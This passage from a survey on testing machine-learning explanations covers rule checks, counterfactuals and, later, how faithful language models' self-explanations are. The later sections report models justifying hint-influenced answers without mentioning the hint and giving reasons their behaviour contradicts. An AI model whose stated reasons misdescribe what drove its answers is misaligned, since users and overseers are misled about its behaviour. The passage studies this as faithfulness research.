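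A rule with no conditions has the highest coverage but explains nothing. A preference for shorter rules favours the false rule about debts over the correct rule about debts and guarantor. A rule's length also depends on the convention used to count its conditions. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, count "debts = 2" as two conditions (at least 2 and at most 2), where most readers would count one.

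Fidelity applies to a rule set that gives a decision for every input. "Refuse if income is at most 2, otherwise approve" agrees with the loan model on 28 of 32 inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%, but it gives the wrong answer for every applicant with an income of 3 or 4, at least two debts and no guarantor. "Refuse if debts are at least 2, otherwise approve" agrees on 20 inputs, or 62.5%, the same score as refusing everyone. A fidelity figure therefore means little without that baseline.

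Researchers also mean different things by fidelity. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, call an explanation faithful if it gives the same prediction as the model for the case at hand, a test that the debts rule passes. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, compare the rules' predictions with the true labels in the data and call the result predictive fidelity. Comparing rules with true labels, like comparing them with human annotations, penalises rules that correctly describe the model's mistakes.

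### Rules that hold with high probability

Anchors is the best-known method for finding rules with few exceptions. It needs only the ability to query the model. Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule an anchor if the case meets its conditions and its precision is at least τ, which they set to 0.95. They can't compute the precision exactly for a large model, so they estimate it from samples and require

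P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small allowed chance of error. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

The basic search starts with the empty rule and creates one candidate for each condition it could add. It estimates each candidate's precision by querying the model on sampled inputs that match the candidate. To save queries, it concentrates them on the candidates that could still have the highest precision. It keeps the best candidate, adds another condition if necessary, and stops once the precision can be said, with sufficient confidence, to have reached τ.

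On the loan model with equally likely inputs, the first round would give estimates near 100% for the income rule, 75% for the debts rule and 75% for "no guarantor". The search would stop with the income rule, which is correct.

But the result depends on D, even if the model stays the same. Suppose only 5% of the sampled inputs include a guarantor, independently of income and debts. Half of the inputs that match the debts rule have an income of 3 or 4, and 5% of those have a guarantor, so the exceptions fall to 2.5%. The debts rule now has a precision of 97.5% and qualifies as an anchor. The income rule is still more precise, but the search accepts any candidate whose precision is within a set tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of three percentage points, it could return the debts rule.

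For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule and take all the other values from a single record in a validation dataset. For text, they replace the other words with similar words of the same grammatical type. One of their anchors for a sentiment model is that "not" and "bad" lead to a positive prediction. All the sampled sentences have the same length as the original, so the 95% figure doesn't show how the model treats these words in a long review.

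An anchor is therefore a weaker claim than a sufficient rule. Up to 5% of matching inputs may be exceptions, that percentage applies only to D, and the estimate itself may be wrong. Setting τ to 1 wouldn't remove the difference, because if 0.3% of matching inputs are exceptions, there is still a 5% chance that 1,000 random samples contain none.

This weaker claim may be enough for some purposes. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, in a user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations. Proving that a lender treats all similar applicants alike requires the stronger claim.

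### Recorded data and possible inputs

A rule can hold for every record in a lender's database of past decisions and still fail for other applicants. Geng and colleagues distinguish data consistency, where the rule has no exceptions among the records, from global consistency, where it has none among all possible inputs. Suppose the loan database contains no applicants with guarantors. The debts rule then has data consistency, because the model refuses everyone in the database who has two or more debts, but not global consistency, because the model would approve an applicant with an income of 3, two debts and a guarantor.

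Geng and colleagues measured how often rules have exceptions, using the Adult dataset of US census records. They trained a decision tree to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained 10,000 of its predictions with several methods. One method, MinSetCover, looks for the shortest rule with no exceptions in the database, but 97.4% of its rules had exceptions among the possible inputs. About 87% of the rules from Anchors, another method, also had exceptions among these inputs.

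Geng and colleagues looked for exceptions using GeCo, a program that searches for counterfactuals, and allowed it to change the input only in ways that still met the rule's conditions. Any counterfactual found this way is an exception to the rule, but GeCo can miss some exceptions, so the true failure rates could be higher.

GeCo can miss exceptions, as the results for two of the researchers' own algorithms show. Both algorithms accept a rule only after GeCo has found no exception to it. But when the researchers ran GeCo again on the finished rules for a neural network that predicts Yelp ratings, it found exceptions to 16% of one algorithm's rules and 23% of the other's. Checking a sample of inputs also missed exceptions. A third algorithm tests rules on the database and on 1,000 sampled inputs, and 37.6% of its rules for a credit dataset still had exceptions.

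Trying every input is rarely possible. If a model has n features with N possible values each, and a rule fixes k of them, a full check takes Nⁿ⁻ᵏ queries. The Yelp data have 34 features, and a typical explanation uses about 10, so a full check takes N²⁴ queries. That is almost 17 million queries with two values per feature and 10²⁴ with ten.

### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

A solver can check all these inputs without listing them. It is a program that takes a set of logical or arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses one to check rules as follows.

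1. Write the model as a set of constraints that link each input to its decision.
2. Add the rule's conditions, and leave all other features free.
3. Add the requirement that the decision differs from the one in the rule.
4. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies everything.

If the solver finds such an input, it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule is sufficient.

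For the debts rule, the constraints are debts ≥ 2, the loan formula, and approval. The rule excludes low debts, so an approved applicant must have a guarantor, and the solver can return income 3, debts 2 and a guarantor as a counterexample. For the income rule, approval requires an income of at least 3, but the rule covers only incomes of at most 2. These constraints contradict each other, so the solver proves the rule without checking its 16 inputs one by one.

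Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees. Each tree adds a number to the score of one class, and the class with the highest score wins. They turn every path through a tree into a constraint of the form "if these features have these values, this tree adds this number".

Their example is a small animal classifier that predicts "reptile" for a pit viper. Anchors explains this prediction with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. For the toad, the amphibian score is 0.0079 because it has no tail, and the reptile score is −0.0445 because it isn't venomous. The model doesn't use hair or teeth, so those two conditions are irrelevant.

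The solver-based method gives a longer explanation: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. These conditions keep the score of every other class at −0.0537 or lower. The reptile score is at least −0.0445 for any animal, so the model predicts "reptile" whenever the conditions hold.

The same solver can repair a rule. The repair algorithm starts with all the features of the case, which are trivially sufficient, and drops each one if the rest still guarantee the decision. It tries the features outside the original rule first, to preserve as much of that rule as possible. For the loan applicant and the debts rule, it could drop income first but would then have to keep both the guarantor and the debts, which gives the rule "debts 2 and no guarantor".

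But if the algorithm tests the guarantor before income, it drops the guarantor, keeps income, and then drops debts as unnecessary. The repaired rule is "income 2", which shares nothing with the original rule. Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest change.

### How often heuristic rules fail an exact check

Ignatiev and colleagues used Anchors to explain the predictions of boosted trees on five datasets, and checked every rule with the solver. The table also compares the average length of the Anchors rules with that of the shortest exact rules.

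| Dataset | Anchors rules with exceptions | Average length, Anchors | Average length, shortest exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Adult | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Anchors fails more often the shorter its rules are compared with exact ones. In the lending data, one or two conditions are usually enough to guarantee the decision, and Anchors nearly always finds them. In the German credit data, an exact rule needs about six conditions, but Anchors stops at about two. It therefore fails this test because of its short rules, which are part of its appeal.

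Marques-Silva (2023) repeats these results in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* as evidence that methods which ignore a model's internals can mislead decision makers. The argument relies on Ribeiro and colleagues' informal description, in which changes to the features outside an anchor "do not matter", but their formal definition allows exceptions.

A rule fails the exact check if it has a single exception anywhere, so even a rule with 99.9% precision fails. The table shows that users can't treat anchors as guarantees, but not that Anchors misses its own 95% target. Checking that requires counting the exceptions. Marques-Silva cites a study that did so and found a significant probability of a wrong prediction.

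These failure rates date from 2019 and 2022 and concern fairly small models of tabular data. The boosted trees, for example, had 50 trees per class, each at most three questions deep. The percentages therefore aren't estimates for current models or for every rule-finding method. But the reason for the failures still applies, because a finite sample cannot exclude rare exceptions.

### Counterexamples that could never occur

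An exact check treats every combination of feature values as possible, including many that are not. In the Adult data, for example, one feature gives a person's marital status and another their relationship to the household. Without a constraint linking the two, a solver may reject a rule because of a counterexample in which a husband is unmarried. Marques-Silva accepts this as a possible criticism of the results in the table above.

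The reply from supporters of formal methods is to give the solver background knowledge. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, add a formula φ that describes which inputs are possible, and look for an input x that satisfies

A(x) ∧ φ(x) ∧ f(x) ≠ c

where c is the decision in the rule. A counterexample now has to match the rule, be possible according to φ and get a different decision. If the loan company accepted guarantors only for applicants with an income of at most 2, all four exceptions to the debts rule would be impossible, and the rule would be correct.

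Yu and colleagues extract this knowledge automatically with a program that searches the training data for regularities without exceptions, such as "every husband is married". They tested it on 62 versions of 24 datasets, using decision lists (ordered if-then rules), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks (whose internal values are restricted to two options). With the extracted knowledge, the share of correct explanations from Anchors rose sharply for all three kinds of model.

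| Model | Correct without background knowledge | Correct with background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Impossible inputs therefore account for much of the earlier failure rate, but more than a quarter of the rules still had exceptions. Background knowledge also shortens exact rules, because fixing one feature can determine the values of others. For decision lists on the Adult data, the shortest exact rules fell from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7.

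The improvement can be trusted only as far as the knowledge is accurate. The extracted regularities were about 99% accurate on unseen test data, but there were about 2,000 per dataset, and the solver discards an input that violates even one. Multiplying these averages suggests that an unseen record violates more than 15 regularities on average, although a few unusual records may account for most of the violations. Some of the discarded counterexamples could therefore describe real people, and the 70 to 74% may be too high.

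A program that learned from the database without guarantors could even infer that guarantors don't exist, and the debts rule would then pass the check again. Background knowledge from a physical law or the lender's own policy doesn't have this problem. Yu and colleagues partly address the problem by listing the regularities on which each explanation depends, so that someone can inspect and reject them.

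Unrealistic inputs also affect the search for rules. LORE and EXPLAN fit a decision tree to artificial inputs around the case. Bobek and Nalepa found that many of the resulting branches, which they call phantom branches, contained no real records, and that the trees also became larger as a result. Their method relies mainly on real records, which avoids this problem but tests the model less thoroughly where records are scarce.

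A check is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator states which inputs count as possible. Someone who wants to know how a lender has treated its customers can reasonably exclude combinations that never occur, but a security tester shouldn't, because an attacker may submit them.

### What exact checks cost

Exact checks were fast on the small boosted trees. Ignatiev and colleagues needed between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per rule on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. Finding the shortest correct replacement for a rule on the German credit data took about 63 seconds on average.

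Rules for linear models are even easier to check, because the worst case is simple to calculate. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. To check a rule, one fixes the features it mentions and sets each of the others to the value that most favours the opposite decision. If the decision stays the same, no other values of those remaining features can change it.

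The loan model happens to have a linear form. An applicant gets 2 points for an income of at least 3, 1 point for a guarantor and 1 point for having at most one debt, and is approved with 3 or more points. Under the debts rule, an applicant can still get 2 points for income and 1 for a guarantor, which is enough for approval, so the rule fails. Under the income rule, an applicant can get at most 2 points, so the rule holds.

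Fernandes and Rocha (*Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, 2026) use this calculation to find the shortest sufficient set of features for linear models that may also decline to decide. They rank features by how much fixing each one improves the worst case, and add them in that order until the decision is safe. On ten datasets, this took between 1.4 and 23 milliseconds on average when the model made a decision, while Anchors took between 0.14 seconds and more than four minutes. When the model declined to decide, the problem was harder in theory, but the average time was still below 0.2 seconds.

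Fernandes and Rocha describe the rules from Anchors as shorter but unfaithful. They didn't measure how often those rules had exceptions, so the experiment is evidence only about speed and length.

For many other kinds of model, finding an exact rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. According to Marques-Silva, practical methods exist for models including decision trees, decision lists, random forests and boosted trees, but neural networks remain a problem. Yu and colleagues computed explanations for binarized networks in about 0.2 seconds each, but the largest hidden layers had only 64 units. Modern language models are many orders of magnitude larger, and their inputs are texts of varying length.

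Solvers also need the model itself, written as constraints. An applicant or a journalist who can only submit queries doesn't have that. They can still disprove the rule by finding a counterexample, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the rule is correct.

Comparing rules with each other can also reveal errors without new queries to the model. If two rules match the same input but give different decisions, at least one of them is wrong for that input. Bobek and Mozolewski measure such contradictions among rules for neighbouring cases. Adding conditions to rules that were too broad reduced the contradiction score by 10.58% on average.

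### Breaking the conditions

All these checks keep the rule's conditions in place and vary everything else. In another test, the evaluator changes an input so that it no longer meets the conditions, then counts how often the decision changes or measures how far the predicted probability moves. The idea is that breaking a rule should affect the prediction if the rule captures something important. An online description by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, attributes this test to Pornprasit and colleagues (2021).

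This test would reject a correct explanation of the loan applicant's refusal. Each rule is sufficient for refusal, so the applicant is still refused when only one is broken. Raising income alone breaks the income rule but doesn't lead to approval, and neither does breaking only the rule about debts and guarantor. Both rules therefore score zero, the same as the false debts rule.

The test is more informative when applied to many applicants. If we raise income to 3 for the 16 applicants who match the income rule, the model approves 12 of them. If we reduce debts to 1 for the 12 refused applicants who match the debts rule, it approves only 4. Income therefore has more influence on these refusals.

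Breaking one condition at a time can reveal a redundant condition that precision misses. For the rule "income at most 2 and debts at least 2", the model still refuses all eight matching applicants when an evaluator breaks only the debts condition, so that condition is redundant. Breaking only the income condition changes the decision for the four who have a guarantor.

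## Can rules and counterfactuals be used to check each other?

Geng and colleagues prove that every valid counterfactual breaks at least one condition of every rule that is sufficient for the original decision. Suppose the model refused the original input, and a valid counterfactual met all the conditions of a rule sufficient for refusal. The model would have to refuse the counterfactual input, because the rule has no exceptions, and also approve it, because the counterfactual is valid. This is impossible because the model gives only one output per input.

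If a counterfactual meets a rule's conditions, at least one of the two explanations is false. Anyone can notice this conflict without access to the model or a reference explanation.

The debts rule for the refused loan applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor) is "if debts are at least 2, refuse". The guarantor option (income 3, debts 2, guarantor) meets the rule's condition, but the model approves it, so the rule is false. The debt option (income 3, debts 1, no guarantor) is also a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't expose the error because the rule doesn't cover applicants with one debt. Eight of the 12 valid counterfactuals have at most one debt, so they don't expose it either. These eight include the closest by Gower distance, which is the debt option. Passing a check against a single counterfactual is therefore weak evidence that a rule is true.

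### Sufficient sets and change sets

The lemma is half of a closer relationship between rules and counterfactuals, which is easiest to see with sets of features. A set of features is sufficient, as before, if fixing them guarantees the decision. It is a change set if changing only features in it can change the decision. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would disqualify it. Researchers call minimal change sets contrastive explanations.

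The loan applicant has two minimal sufficient sets, {income} and {debts, guarantor}, and two minimal change sets, {income, debts} and {income, guarantor}. Each sufficient set shares a feature with each change set.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. It is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. For the two change sets above, the only minimal hitting sets are {income}, because income is in both, and {debts, guarantor}, which takes one feature from each. These are the applicant's minimal sufficient sets. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets are the minimal change sets.

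Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this duality holds in general, using Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faulty systems. A direct proof is short:

1. Suppose a sufficient set and a change set have no feature in common. Some input gets a different decision although it differs from the applicant only in the change set. That input keeps every value in the sufficient set, so the model should not have changed its decision. Every sufficient set therefore hits every change set.
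2. Suppose a set hits every change set but isn't sufficient. Then some input keeps the values in the set and gets a different decision. The features that differ form a change set that our set doesn't hit, which is a contradiction.
3. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the change sets, and the minimal ones correspond too.

Conversely, a set that shares at least one feature with every sufficient set must be a change set. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states that a set can flip the decision exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. If the set could not flip the decision, the features outside it would therefore form a sufficient set that shares no features with it, which contradicts the assumption.

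If changing one feature is enough to flip the decision, every sufficient set must contain that feature, so a counterfactual with a single change refutes every rule that omits the changed feature. Counterfactuals with many changes are weaker tests because they are likely to break some condition of almost any rule, so the rule no longer applies to them. Sparsity is usually defended as a convenience for the user, but it also makes a counterfactual more useful for checking rules.

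Counterfactual methods differ greatly in how many features they change. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) explained 3,755 decisions made by boosted trees and small neural networks on 21 datasets. At least half of the minimal change sets they found contained only one feature. Valid counterfactuals from DiCE changed about two features on average, while those from the Wachter method changed about 20.

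Comparing only features isn't enough for rules that use ranges. "If income is at least 2, refuse" mentions income, which is in both of the applicant's minimal change sets, but the guarantor option still meets the rule's condition. Geng and colleagues therefore state their duality theorem for conditions instead of features. A sufficient rule must contain at least one condition that the counterfactual breaks.

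### Checking explanations against each other

These results give a procedure that needs no reference explanation:

1. Collect rules and counterfactuals for the same decision, preferably from several methods of each kind.
2. For each pair, check whether the counterfactual meets all the rule's conditions. If it does, the two conflict.
3. Submit the counterfactual from each conflict to the model. If the decision changes, the rule has an exception. If it stays the same, the counterfactual is invalid.

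The next table applies this to three rules for refusal and three proposed counterfactuals. The last counterfactual is the credit officer's advice to pay off both debts, which leaves the applicant with income 2, no debts and no guarantor.

| Rule for refusal | Debt option | Guarantor option | Pay off both debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most 2 | compatible | compatible | conflict |
| Debts at least 2 | compatible | conflict | compatible |
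| Debts at least 2, no guarantor | compatible | compatible | compatible |

Two queries to the model settle both conflicts. The model approves the guarantor option, so the debts rule is false. It refuses the applicant who has paid off both debts, so that counterfactual is invalid and no longer contradicts the income rule.

The debts rule and the credit officer's advice are both wrong, but they are compatible because both are based on the mistaken idea that debts alone decide the case. An evaluator who had collected only these two would have found no conflict. The procedure works best when the methods make different mistakes.

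If the model is easy to query, it makes sense to submit every counterfactual at the start. Each valid one can then be used to test every rule without further queries, so ten queries are enough for 100 comparisons between ten counterfactuals and ten rules.

### Building rules from counterfactuals

Geng and colleagues use the duality to find rules as well as check them. In principle, one could list all counterfactuals for a decision and compute the minimal sets of conditions that exclude every one of them. But counterfactual methods rarely return a complete list, so the researchers build the rule in stages:

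1. Start with a candidate rule, which can be empty.
2. Search for counterfactuals that meet its conditions. If the search finds none, accept the rule.
3. For each counterfactual found, list the conditions that the applicant meets and the counterfactual breaks.
4. Find the minimal sets of conditions that include at least one from each list. Add each set to the candidate to make a new, longer candidate, and return to step 2.

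Suppose the first search for the loan applicant returns only the debt option. This option breaks "income at most 2" and "debts at least 2", so each condition becomes a candidate rule. A search within the debts rule then finds the guarantor option, which breaks "income at most 2" and "no guarantor". Adding "no guarantor" to the debts rule gives the correct rule "debts at least 2 and no guarantor". Adding the income condition instead also gives a correct rule, but its debts condition is redundant. A search within the income rule finds nothing, so the algorithm can accept that rule.

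The result depends on the counterfactual search. Geng and colleagues compared 13 counterfactual methods and chose GeCo, the only one that reliably handled such constraints without unnecessary changes. GeCo missed exceptions less often on a credit-risk dataset from FICO than on the Yelp data (for 9% and 1% of the rules from the two algorithms), and a second run found no missed exceptions on two other datasets. But GeCo had also guided the search for these rules, so the results would not show any kind of exception that it always misses.

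The rules can also be narrower than necessary, because the algorithms take every limit from the applicant's own values. An applicant with income 1 would get the rule "if income is at most 1, refuse", even though the model also refuses everyone with income 2.

Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) do the reverse and turn a counterfactual into a rule for the new decision. Their method keeps the changed features at their new values and tests the other features one at a time. If a solver can prove that the new decision holds for every value of a feature, the method leaves that feature free. The guarantor option becomes the rule "if income is 3 and there is a guarantor, approve", which applies for any number of debts. The debts rule refuses some of the same applicants, so the two rules cannot both be sufficient.

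An extended counterfactual of this kind can test more rules than a single input can. For boosted trees, the method left 58% of the features free on average. For neural networks, it left only 17% free, and in 22% of cases the rule covered only the original counterfactual. Choosing counterfactuals further from the decision boundary raised the share of free features to 22% and halved the share of such rules.

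### Rules with known exceptions

The lemma does not apply to rules that hold only with high probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a small decision tree. If one feature keeps its value, 15 of the 16 matching inputs get the same decision, so the rule has a precision of 93.75%. It meets a threshold of 93%, even though the remaining input is a valid counterfactual that satisfies the rule's condition. The rule and the counterfactual conflict, but both are correct by their own definitions. To refute the rule, an evaluator would have to estimate its precision and show that it is below the threshold.

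The duality fails too, because it assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it grows. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that this isn't true of probabilistic explanations of single decisions. The loan model, for example, refuses an applicant with income 2, debts 2 and a guarantor. The rule "refuse everyone" has a precision of 62.5%, but adding the condition "has a guarantor" lowers it to 50%. At a threshold of 60%, the added condition would therefore make a sufficient rule insufficient.

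### Different assumptions about possible inputs

Rules and counterfactuals can check each other only if they concern the same set of possible inputs. The debts rule is correct if the lender accepts guarantors only for applicants with income of at most 2. But a counterfactual method that doesn't know about this policy could propose the guarantor option to an applicant with income above 2, and the model would approve it when queried. The evaluator would then wrongly reject the rule because of an application that nobody can submit.

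If both methods take the policy into account, the duality still holds, but the sets change. The sufficient set {debts, guarantor} shrinks to {debts}, and {income, debts} is the only minimal change set left. Such background knowledge shortens rules, but *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that it makes contrastive explanations larger.

A counterfactual search can also be too restricted. If the applicant knows nobody who could be a guarantor, an advice tool may sensibly leave that feature unchanged. The search will then never find the guarantor option, so the debts rule will pass every check even though it is false for applicants who have guarantors. A search meant to test rules should therefore include changes that would be useless as advice, such as a change of age or sex.

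Some proof methods consider too many cases. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several smaller networks. One of its methods uses a stricter notion of sufficiency that treats these networks separately. A set of inputs that passes this test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a failure doesn't show that changing any single input would change the decision. Confirming that changing a set of inputs can change the decision requires querying the whole model.

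### Missed counterfactuals

A method may fail to find a counterfactual that exists. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the exact search always succeeded. DiCE returned a valid counterfactual in nearly every case and Growing Spheres in at least 98% of cases, but the Wachter method succeeded in only 89% of cases for neural networks and 92% for boosted trees.

Even when a method succeeds, it usually returns only a few of the possible counterfactuals. In the 2020 study by Ignatiev and colleagues, decisions in the German credit data had 67 minimal change sets on average, compared with two in the lending data. So a rule for the German credit data can pass a check against one counterfactual and still fail against many others. Using a solver on a fairly small boosted-tree model, the researchers listed all the minimal change sets for a German credit decision in 17 seconds on average.

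When a model has more than two possible decisions, a rule needs to be checked against counterfactuals that lead to any of the other decisions. If the lender could also send applications to manual review, a rule for refusal might exclude every approved input but still include some that go to review. A search for approvals alone would miss these exceptions. As Ignatiev and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, the duality holds only when counterfactuals can lead to any other decision.

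### The trivial rule

Geng and colleagues call a rule that only repeats the application the trivial rule. It passes all these checks because every counterfactual changes some part of the application and so no longer matches the rule. Rewarding rules only for avoiding conflicts would favour the trivial rule over more informative ones.

A valid counterfactual that breaks exactly one of a rule's conditions also proves that the rule needs that condition. Without it, the counterfactual would meet all the remaining conditions but have a different outcome, making it an exception to the rule. For the rule "debts at least 2, no guarantor", the debt option breaks only the debts condition and the guarantor option breaks only the guarantor condition, so both conditions are necessary.

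The trivial rule fails this test. The model refuses all seven inputs that differ from the applicant's in exactly one feature, so removing any one of the three conditions still leaves a sufficient rule.

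## How can a free-text explanation be tested?

To test a free-text explanation, an evaluator first has to work out what model behavior would make it false. This is unnecessary for a rule because it states its conditions, so the evaluator can start looking for exceptions at once.

One explanation for the refused loan applicant (income 2, debts 2, no guarantor) was that the income is too low, and that at this income neither fewer debts nor a guarantor would have helped. This implies that the model refuses all eight inputs with income 2, and eight queries confirm that it does. No query could count against the explanation "weak overall financial profile", because a defender could reply that the profile was now stronger if the model approved the applicant after a change, and still weak if it refused again.

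It is often unclear whether an explanation settles how a model would answer another question. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a language model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation also settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought it didn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The questions that can be used to test an explanation therefore depend partly on who reads it.

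Unlike the loan model, a language model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input on different runs, which makes its explanations harder to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, in which a model explains its own answers, and that a single run is not definitive evidence. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) checked more structured self-explanations, including counterfactuals written by the model, against the model's later answers. It found no equally easy way to check free-text explanations, and so no reason to trust them more.

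### Predicting the model's other answers

One solution is to let a reader do the translating. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2017 and 2020, and were the first to apply it to free text. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
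2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to settle.
3. An observer reads the explanation and infers how the model will answer each related question, or marks it as impossible to infer.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the evaluator counts the matches.

The main score is called simulation precision:

precision = (1/|C|) Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)], summed over all x′ in C

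Here C is the set of related questions that the observer could answer from the explanation, h(x′) is the observer's inference and f(x′) is the model's actual answer. This score is close to the precision of a rule, except that the observer decides which inputs the explanation covers. A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in C, so it is higher when the explanation lets the observer answer more varied questions.

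For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not common there. This explanation is reasonable about Morocco, but it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 behaves. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. Explanations written before the answer (chain-of-thought reasoning) did no better overall than those written afterwards. To check that the test could recognise a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues made the model argue for answers it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02), although different people's ratings correlated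 with each other at about 0.38. The models are old, but this result supports the earlier warning that a convincing explanation can be wrong about the model.

Precision alone can flatter an explanation, because the observer might have predicted just as well without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

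gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ is the share with it. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means that the explanation misled the observer. (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same with-and-without comparison to set feature attributions, put into words, against a model's own rationales.)

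Suppose an observer has to predict the loan model's decision on the 31 inputs other than the applicant's. Without an explanation, the observer assumes the model will refuse those too. The credit officer's note, "Two open debts are too many on this income", leads the observer to think that open debts determine the decision.

| Explanation | Observer's prediction | Correct (of 31) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
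| None | Always refuse | 19 | |
| "The income is too low" | Refuse if income is at most 2, otherwise approve | 27 | 67% |
| Credit officer's note | Refuse if debts are at least 2, otherwise approve | 19 | 0% |

With the officer's note, the observer is right about 61% of the inputs, no better than with no explanation. The correct explanation doesn't reach 100% because the observer assumed that a higher income would always be enough. That assumption was not in the explanation, so the score reflects the observer's assumptions as well as the text.

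Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and five language models acted as observers. Self-explanations improved the observers' predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

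Part of the shortfall comes from randomness. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 35.6%, but its answers vary so much between runs that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach only 77.8%. Other failures come from the explanations. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it avoided active intervention, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

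### Planted hints

Another approach is to give the model a known reason to choose a particular answer. The evaluator asks a question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If adding the hint changes the answer, the hint is a cause of the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues made the approach widely known in 2023 by showing that models often justify such answers without mentioning the hint.

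The evaluator also needs cases in which the hint made no difference, because otherwise a model could pass by always blaming the hint. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine both kinds of case in one score:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of answers influenced by the hint that an observer recognises as influenced after reading the model's reasoning. Specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that the observer recognises as uninfluenced. An observer who always blames the hint has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the G-mean, which is the geometric mean of the two, is 0.

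In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain another model's verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had first stated an opinion. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, including the half that the opinion had not affected.

The hint test checks only one cause of the model's answer, so an explanation can mention the hint correctly and be wrong about everything else. If the model ignores the hint, the evaluator has no influenced answer to examine. Mayne and colleagues argue that the test is becoming less useful because hints mislead newer models less often. But how often a hint changes the answer depends on both the hint and the model. One set of hints used by Hase and Potts changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 35% of questions, and another set did so on 16%.

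Good results with hints may also not extend to other causes. Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that helps an observer predict the models' answers on changed inputs. Training with planted hints improved the observer's score by 35 points, while training on more general changes, in which a language model inverted a question or asked about something else, improved it by 2 points. Karvonen and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that hint tests can overstate how well a method works in general.

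The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 35 points are in G-mean and the 2 points are in plain accuracy. Hase and Potts also made the general questions deliberately hard by keeping only those where the model's answer differed from the one the observer would have given. But other results support the same conclusion. On two of four datasets, the improvement on general questions came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, even to an observer who didn't read the reasoning. Training on one kind of change didn't help with the other. Even among hints, training worked much better for those that favoured an answer (G-mean rose from 34% to 72%) than for those that argued against one (53% to 57%).

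### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

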